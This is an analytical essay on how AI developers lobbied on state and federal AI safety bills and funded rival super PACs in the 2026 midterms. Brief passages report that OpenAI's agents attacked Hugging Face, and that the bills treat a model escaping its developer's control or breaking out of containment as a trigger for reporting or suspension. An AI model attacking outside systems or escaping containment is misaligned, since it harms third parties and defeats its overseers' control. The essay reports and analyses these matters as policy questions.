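A company can praise regulation in an essay while its lobbyists try to weaken a bill, so developers' statements should be compared with the laws they backed and the wording they wanted. The table covers four state bills and the moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Google and Meta often let trade associations argue for them.

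| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024): safety plans, audits, ability to shut models down | Asked for amendments, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Federal moratorium (2025) | Opposed | Wanted federal law to override state AI laws | Lobbied for it, by press accounts | Lobbied for it, by press accounts | Senate removed it, 99 to 1, in July 2025 |
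| California SB 53 (2025): published safety frameworks, incident reports | Supported | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it; Meta welcomed it after signing | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025): similar to SB 53 | Criticised the first version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it | Governor signed a narrower version in December 2025 |
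| Illinois SB 315 (2026): frontier safety rules | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Passed in 2026 |

### The state laws

In July 2024 Anthropic told Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, that it would support the bill if he amended it. Its main objections were to creating a state agency for frontier models and to letting the state sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it did not quite endorse the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

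This is the clearest case of a developer's request changing the text of a bill, and the change weakened the bill. Anthropic argued that companies should work out their own precautions and pay damages if these failed. That was defensible in 2024, when nobody knew which precautions worked, but the threat of a lawsuit is much better suited to ordinary accidents than to a catastrophe that might leave nobody to sue. Anthropic was still more favorable to the bill than the other three companies, which opposed it even after the amendments.

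SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year, requires much less. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law's main effect on the company was to let California penalise it for breaking its own promises. Even that effect may be small because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. If Anthropic promises less in the compliance framework than in the voluntary policy, the state can enforce only the lesser promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did nothing to prevent that.

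Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This gives Anthropic too much credit for the RAISE Act. When the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, Clark said Anthropic had taken no position, and he complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

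Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws is better evidence that it will go against its own commercial interest, because the moratorium would have freed Anthropic from those laws too. In June 2025 Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium and for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI had suggested in March that companies should get relief from state laws in return for voluntarily cooperating with the federal government.

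The effort continued after the moratorium's defeat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Democrats, some of Trump's supporters and the attorneys general of 22 states soon opposed the order, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports.

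### Why a company's support does not show that it had influence

The Senate rejected the moratorium, as Anthropic had wanted, but 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to it, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise on it the night before the vote. The governors probably had more influence on senators than Anthropic did.

It is also impossible to know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 without Anthropic's endorsement. After vetoing SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, five days before the legislature's final vote, when the text was nearly settled. The endorsement may still have helped, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after companies complained and could now point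 to a leading developer that thought SB 53 workable.

Companies also choose which bills to support, and they have reason to choose likely winners. If a developer endorses only bills that already have at least an 80% chance of passing, about four-fifths or more of them should pass even if the developer has no influence. A long list of successful endorsements therefore does not by itself show that a company influenced lawmakers.

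For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues randomly selected 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed the issues for four years. Policy did not change on most of them. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because rich and poor groups were often allies. Protecting existing policy was much easier than changing it. If AI is similar, a company that asks for a new law needs far more influence than one that wants Congress to do nothing, and would be less likely to succeed with the same lobbying budget.

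### What lobbying reports leave out

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Google well over $10 million. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported roughly $3 million. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), so it must have averaged at least roughly $1.5 million a quarter.

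These totals are a poor guide to the fight over AI safety. Meta's covers privacy, children's safety, tax and much else, and none includes state lobbying. Mother Jones found that Anthropic had spent at least $90,000 in California in a year to promote policies favourable to data centres, and that it had lobbyists in Tennessee and North Carolina. Trade associations file the reports on their own lobbying, even when a company's dues help fund it. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying do not have to register as lobbyists. Election spending is recorded separately.

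The totals also leave out forms of influence other than lobbying. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how industry might capture US regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers think the problem is. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influencing academics, and nine mentioned managing information. The experts worried that such influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

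The study has a small sample and records expert opinion rather than the measured effect of any company's efforts, but its main finding is plausible. A developer that persuades legislators to think of AI safety as a matter of testing and disclosure gains considerable influence before anyone drafts a bill, without spending anything it has to report.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft is unusually good evidence of what the company wanted, because the company chose the words and did not expect the public to read them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or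 of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so AI-powered fraud would not count however much money people lost.

Under this procedure, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on what they found. An evaluator who discovered an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal department or official could suspend it.

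The instructions to the judge would make such an order hard to get. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's, and that the court would decide every question without deferring to either of them. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin, of Encode AI, complained that nothing told it to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He added that the department would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.

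Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The terms below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

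| Clause | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight |
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence, which the department can revoke |
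| Payment by developers | Allowed, but not by result | The same rule for yearly compliance auditors; licensed evaluators must prove their independence from the industry |
| Report of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can suspend a model | A federal judge, if the department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days at first and then 90 days at a time; the developer can challenge the order |
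| Later rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The department must set minimum standards within 180 days and keep them up to date |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

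The two bills differ over who may be an evaluator, who can stop a model and whether the rules can change later. They differ much less over the two provisions that news reports emphasized, the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people and the payments to evaluators. The threshold is the same in both bills, and Anthropic took it from California law. FRONTIER also lets developers pay their compliance auditors on the same condition.

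FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft differ on when the government could stop a model. Under FRONTIER, the secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger left no time for it. The company could then demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to argue its case first, and the model would ordinarily stay in use until the department won.

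Anthropic has an obvious interest in this. Its third-quarter revenue was about $183 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales for 45 days would cost it more than $8 billion. An order against one model would cost less, since customers could use another, but a mistaken or malicious one could still do a lot of damage. For people who think of AI accidents as large but recoverable, that is a persuasive reason to involve a judge early. Someone who fears losing control of AI permanently, a fear Anthropic has for years described as reasonable, would accept many mistaken suspensions to avoid one that came too late.

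### The critics and a partial defence

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad" in one of many comments Mowshowitz collected on his blog, thezvi. Calvin thought that passing it would leave people less protected than existing law does. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests were winning out over its safety concerns, and argued that the draft's rigidity was indefensible when Clark himself thought AI might be fully improving itself within a year. The draft would have overridden the state laws, after which only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

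Mowshowitz was also angry about the timing. Congress was about to enter its lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of new members, and he expected the next Congress to be keener on regulation. FRONTIER was already a compromise from before the summer's incidents, and he saw no need for a safety company to offer something weaker after them. He concluded that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it wanted the government to be able to enforce rules against everyone. He had not yet had time to read the bill, so he based this first verdict on the accounts of people who had.

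Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He agreed that it was weaker than FRONTIER, mainly because it lacked rulemaking and had a weaker emergency power, but noted that those are the easiest provisions for a hostile president to abuse. He also liked its improvements on continuous auditing and auditors' access to information. Hashim credited the draft with good security provisions and with addressing AI that automates AI research.

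Bullock's defence is stronger for Anthropic than for most companies. The Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic in February, and in June the Commerce Department's export restrictions led it to disable its two best models for almost three weeks. American Action Forum, a think tank, treats the June episode as a reason for Congress to write a clear statute. But a president's abuse of emergency powers is not a reason for evaluators to certify themselves. Bullock thought a licence was the bare minimum, because unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

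The missing licence is also odd given Anthropic's earlier statements. Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in April 2023 that governments should license private regulators for AI, according to Policy Gradients. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wanted either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, the legislative proposal released with the essay, also included penalties based on a company's global revenue (Quartz, 2026).

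In the same framework, Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* treated the draft as a contradiction of that sentence, though strictly it wasn't one, because Anthropic could answer that the draft was the strong federal law. Under the framework, however, Congress should override state laws only if its own law matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, argued that the draft failed this test. He was right at least about licensing, so by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not have overridden state law at all.

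Anthropic's reported objections to a Senate bill suggest that this was more likely a preference than an oversight. Three senators, including the majority leader John Thune, were close to proposing a bill about advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. This account is thin, since it comes from Newsquawk's summary of anonymous sources in the newsletter Punchbowl. But it is consistent with the October draft, which also combines strong disclosure with a weak power to stop anything.

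### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces at length on thezvi. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company would eventually like. Mowshowitz accepted that a company circulates what it is asking for rather than its ideal law, but he took the draft to mean that Anthropic was roughly content with a compromise he found unacceptable.

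Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He still thought common federal standards made sense for test disclosure and incident reporting, but he promised new wording to clarify that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called its original wording "not precise enough". That description understates the problem, because the clause would have stopped a state court from suspending a dangerous model.

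He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody could use the power. He also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If courts would have read it that way, the government could have repeated its June restrictions, and the draft would have protected Anthropic less than its critics thought.

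Cimino pointed out two changes Anthropic made to the draft because of the summer's incidents. A court could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. Even Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement. The reporting duty also addresses part of his complaint about the thresholds. He thought an incident like the Hugging Face attack would have triggered nothing, because it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would apparently have had to report the attack under the draft, although the government might well have been unable to suspend the agents responsible.

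Cimino added that Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators. FRONTIER had already offered one in July. Its licensing rules require evaluators to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence. The government must also revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. Because evaluators could lose their whole business this way, they have much less reason to please any one customer.

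### How far the FRONTIER Act would bind developers

FRONTIER would plainly cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would have to retain a licensed evaluator, who could see unredacted records at any time. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement.

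The bill's fines are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. A developer that ignored most of its duties would pay up to $1 million per violation per day, or about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or about 5%. A company that expected to win the race might willingly pay that. The bill has stronger tools than fines. Wilfully defying an emergency order is a crime, and the attorney general can ask a court to make a company comply with its reporting duties.

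The rules also leave a gap for companies that sell nothing. The yearly audit applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and the licensed evaluators only to the very large ones, so Safe Superintelligence could spend billions on a frontier model and escape both as long as it had no customers. An emergency order could still reach it if its model was large enough. Even a company with the most dangerous model would avoid most of the scrutiny if it stayed out of the market to avoid commercial pressure.

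FRONTIER has the same basic weakness as Anthropic's draft because it too would override the state rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Its sponsors think a national standard justifies this. The Democrat Scott Peters preferred uniform rules to a patchwork of fifty states, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Some opponents of broad preemption hold a similar view. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep control of deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. His own bill would nonetheless require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and FRONTIER would probably prevent Utah from passing at least part of it.

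### The five principles of November

Amodei's essay of 30 November went well beyond the leaked draft. He wanted a federal law with at least five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
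3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Several of these address complaints about the October draft. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the testers would be government agencies or government-licensed organisations, and the government could block training and internal use through a defined administrative process. If that summary is accurate, Amodei no longer insisted that a judge decide first. He also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard for the states, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by carelessness.

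The critics probably deserve some credit for this change, because it happened within six weeks and on the points they had attacked. But Anthropic may have been heading in this direction anyway, since Cimino had already said in October that the company was still trying to turn the ideas in Amodei's September essay into policy. Essays are also not binding, and Anthropic's October draft was weaker than its June essay, so the next version of the bill deserves a closer reading than the principles do.

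The proposed waiting period may well hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes it hard to explain as an attempt to hold them back. The wait would hurt companies more if AI does more of their research, and Anthropic relies heavily on Claude for its own. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the newest one out of research on its successors for half to three-quarters of the time, compared with about 12% under the company's own 14-day rule.

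The first three principles would bind it less, because it already writes risk reports, tests its models and has promised access to outside evaluators. They would matter more for less careful companies, if the rules could be enforced at all. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it wanted to. He also found that evaluators at the leading companies were not getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, because even companies with nothing shameful to hide have trade secrets. A legal right of access would help where these voluntary promises have fallen short.

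Hot Air also suspected that the evaluators would come from a network of organisations that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' friends fund or influence, which would give one company power over its competitors. It mostly insinuated this, but the AI safety field is small and many of its members know one another. Independence rules like FRONTIER's would be a sensible answer, whoever the evaluators were.

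Some members of Congress still consider the five principles far too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that lawmakers must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so. The bill, which no frontier company has asked for, would restrict every developer much more than anything the developers have proposed.

### OpenAI's proposals

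OpenAI's stated position has changed at least as much as Anthropic's. In March 2025, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. In early June 2026, eight days before Anthropic released its framework, OpenAI published its own plan for governing frontier AI. The plan's outside evaluator could not block a model's deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what the plan needed to work did not exist yet, and that policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to build much of it.

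On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. By then its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a senator had opened an investigation into the breach, and several states had passed laws of their own. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, or it may have expected regulation and preferred one federal rulebook to many state ones. Bores's complaint that OpenAI had worked against compulsory outside audits in several states gives some support to the second explanation.

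Altman and Brockman's essay at the end of November proposed shared standards and a limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which sounds stricter than anything OpenAI had asked for before. Such a limit would bind OpenAI only if somebody outside the company could decide that a model had crossed it and stop the company from going further. The June plan gave nobody that power. An evaluator could have reported that GPT-6 Astra was too dangerous to release, and OpenAI could still have released it immediately.

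## Election spending for and against AI regulation

AI executives, employees and investors also try to influence who writes the laws. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of political committees spent tens of millions of dollars each, mostly on races for Congress. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state laws, while the other, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. People who had made their money in AI or invested in it funded much of both networks, and both supported Republicans and Democrats.

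### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million in pledges, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. It planned to help friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the AI industry back. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democrats. Vlasto also works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two leaders modeled Leading the Future on Fairshake's 2024 campaign.

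The main super PAC passes money to two others, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main super PAC reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to NOTUS (2026). Nearly all of that came from four people, who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The rest of the $125 million was presumably a mix of promises and gifts to the affiliates. By the election, Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their gifts to $25 million each, according to filings reported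 in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The filings also don't fully show how the network spent the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the Brockmans had promised $50 million in total. At the end of September 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Some post-election reports still credit the couple with $50 million in political gifts, presumably because they also count a separate gift to MAGA Inc., a committee that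 supports President Trump.

OpenAI's own employees seem to have changed Brockman's mind. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages, and NDTV Profit also reports massive pushback from staff. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, announced he wouldn't give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, so the donors may have been disappointed with the results as well as embarrassed.

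### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC can support either.

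On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. The announcement (Anthropic, 2026) listed the policies Anthropic hoped the group would promote, including opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. It didn't mention any limit on using the money in elections, and journalists naturally assumed there was none. Bloomberg Government, for example, headlined its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

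Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* showed in April that the assumption was wrong. Anthropic had restricted the gift to educating the public and promoting safe AI. It disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract at the time, so the restriction may have had more to do with that law than with any reluctance to buy campaign advertisements.

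Anthropic was much clearer when it gave another $20 million in July, stating that neither gift could be used to influence the election of a candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026). But for two months in the spring, politicians had believed that one of the world's richest AI companies was paying for campaigns against their opponents, or against them. Transformer wrote that this had probably helped Public First, which looked like a match for Leading the Future without having the money. Because Anthropic campaigns for transparency, it should have corrected the reports sooner.

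The restriction is also weaker than it sounds. Elections can't be a 501(c)(4) group's main activity, which regulators generally take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. A group with $39 million from ordinary donors could therefore spend just under $19.5 million on elections. If it also had $40 million that it could spend only on education, it could spend the entire $39 million on elections and still stay below half. Anthropic's gifts may therefore have freed much more of other donors' money for campaigns, although tax officials could enforce a stricter limit. The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer, but the advertisement need not count as electoral because it only asked viewers to call him.

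Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Reports disagree about how much Anthropic employees gave. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* says they gave another $2.15 million that quarter. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the total for Amodei and five employees at just over $2.2 million, which would make the employees' share about $1.2 million. Axios found that employees of Google and OpenAI also gave to the super PAC.

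Public First PAC raised $3.4 million that quarter and gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which received nearly $10 million more from Public First Action. About three-quarters of the money Jobs and Democracy received from its affiliates in those months therefore came from donors whose names aren't public, who did not include Anthropic if the restriction held.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
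|---|---|---|
| Raised or promised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025, $140 million later | More than $80 million by about the end of June 2026 |
| Received, according to federal filings | $50.3 million by the main super PAC in 2025 | $3.4 million by Public First PAC in April to June 2026 |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |

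The spending totals add up to $117 million. But the writer Molly White, whose count Stan cites, found only $79 million spent by AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. Part of the difference probably comes from spending on state elections and on advertising that doesn't legally count as campaigning. Some AI money also went through neither network. Meta planned to put $65 million into two super PACs of its own for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

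### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who helped write the state's RAISE Act, as its first target. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

The advertisements against Bores were mainly about immigration. He had once worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Think Big's mailings accused him of hypocrisy. Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. He pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was a donor to Leading the Future.

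Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. HR NEWS (2026) cites $13.2 million for Public First, which brings the combined total closer to the $21.3 million that Sledge (2026) found in federal records for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1%.

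Lasher beat Bores by about four points, a gap that would have closed if one voter in fifty had switched to Bores, so the attacks on Bores could have decided the race. But Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as its rival spent against him. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul also supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf.

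The attacks may have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's organisation favours AI regulation, and a little-known candidate's support often grows during a campaign anyway. But Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, which is odd given that it spent $8 million on the race.

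Lasher's win hardly seems like a victory for light regulation, since he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Any gain for Leading the Future was in warning other legislators. Bores thought its donors wanted to make an example of him.

It isn't clear that the warning worked. On the same day, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race after denouncing AI super PACs and defying White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. Around that time, Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, and its organisers attributed the donations to anger at the campaign against candidates who supported regulation. Still, nobody can count the legislators who decided not to regulate AI after watching the race.

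The race was also expensive for Public First, which spent more than half of its primary money on one candidate who lost. By Sledge's count, the networks spent a combined $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First.

### What happened in November

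Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to seriously contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, even though Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

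In the last weeks of the campaign, American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

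Democrats won across the country on 3 November, including in places where they had not been competitive for years. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 (85%) had won by the time of NDTV Profit's count. Two of its races were still uncalled, including the Mississippi Senate race, where it backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Its final total will therefore be between 41 and 43 wins, or at most 90%.

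Two of Public First's winners had shaped well-known state AI laws. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting his campaign. Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law and made it central to his campaign in the state's 8th district. Public First's win rate may understate the importance of these two wins, because few members of Congress have drafted an AI law. But the Republicans Public First backed did badly. Leading the Future's Republicans also did badly in close races. It spent more than $500,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost.

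### Why the win rates do not measure influence

A group that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its money achieves nothing, as will a company that endorses only bills likely to pass. Suppose candidates have a 95% chance of winning in safe seats and a 40% chance in contested ones, and advertising changes neither. These percentages and the numbers of seats below are invented.

| | Safe seats | Contested seats | Expected wins |
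|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 8 | 41.2 of 48 |
| Group B | 6 | 11 | 10.1 of 17 |

Without influencing any voters, these groups would win about 86% and 59% of their races, almost exactly the same shares as Leading the Future and Public First. The real networks may not have chosen their candidates in these proportions, but Leading the Future did back many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI.

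In *Election results*, White looked at primary spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups in 88 House and Senate seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side. The first figure is higher because it gives a $50,000 gift the same weight as an $8 million campaign, and the groups evidently spent the most where winning was hardest.

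The national swing toward Democrats also makes it hard to tell whether the spending worked. A network that backed mostly Democrats in close races would have looked effective in November, and one that backed mostly Republicans would have looked ineffective, whatever their advertisements said about AI. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Graham's defeat was more surprising than most, but many Republicans without any AI money lost as well. The $4.8 million wasn't enough to save her seat, but her defeat doesn't show that the money caused it.

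Any voters swayed by these advertisements weren't necessarily expressing a view on AI. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's practice of talking about whatever local voters cared about. In Texas it praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower the cost of living. By July, AI committees had filled local media with advertisements about public safety and living costs that never mentioned AI, according to Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026).

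Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters hoped. The super PAC Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The super PAC can count both men among its successes, but it's hard to see what its donors gained.

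### What a sound estimate would need

Influence on elections and influence on policy need separate measurement. For elections, the question is how many more votes a candidate got than he would have got without the money. A researcher could compare candidates who received it with similar candidates who didn't, using forecasts made before the spending began. If V is a candidate's actual share of the vote and E is the forecast, the estimated effect is

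(V − E for backed candidates) − (V − E for similar candidates without backing)

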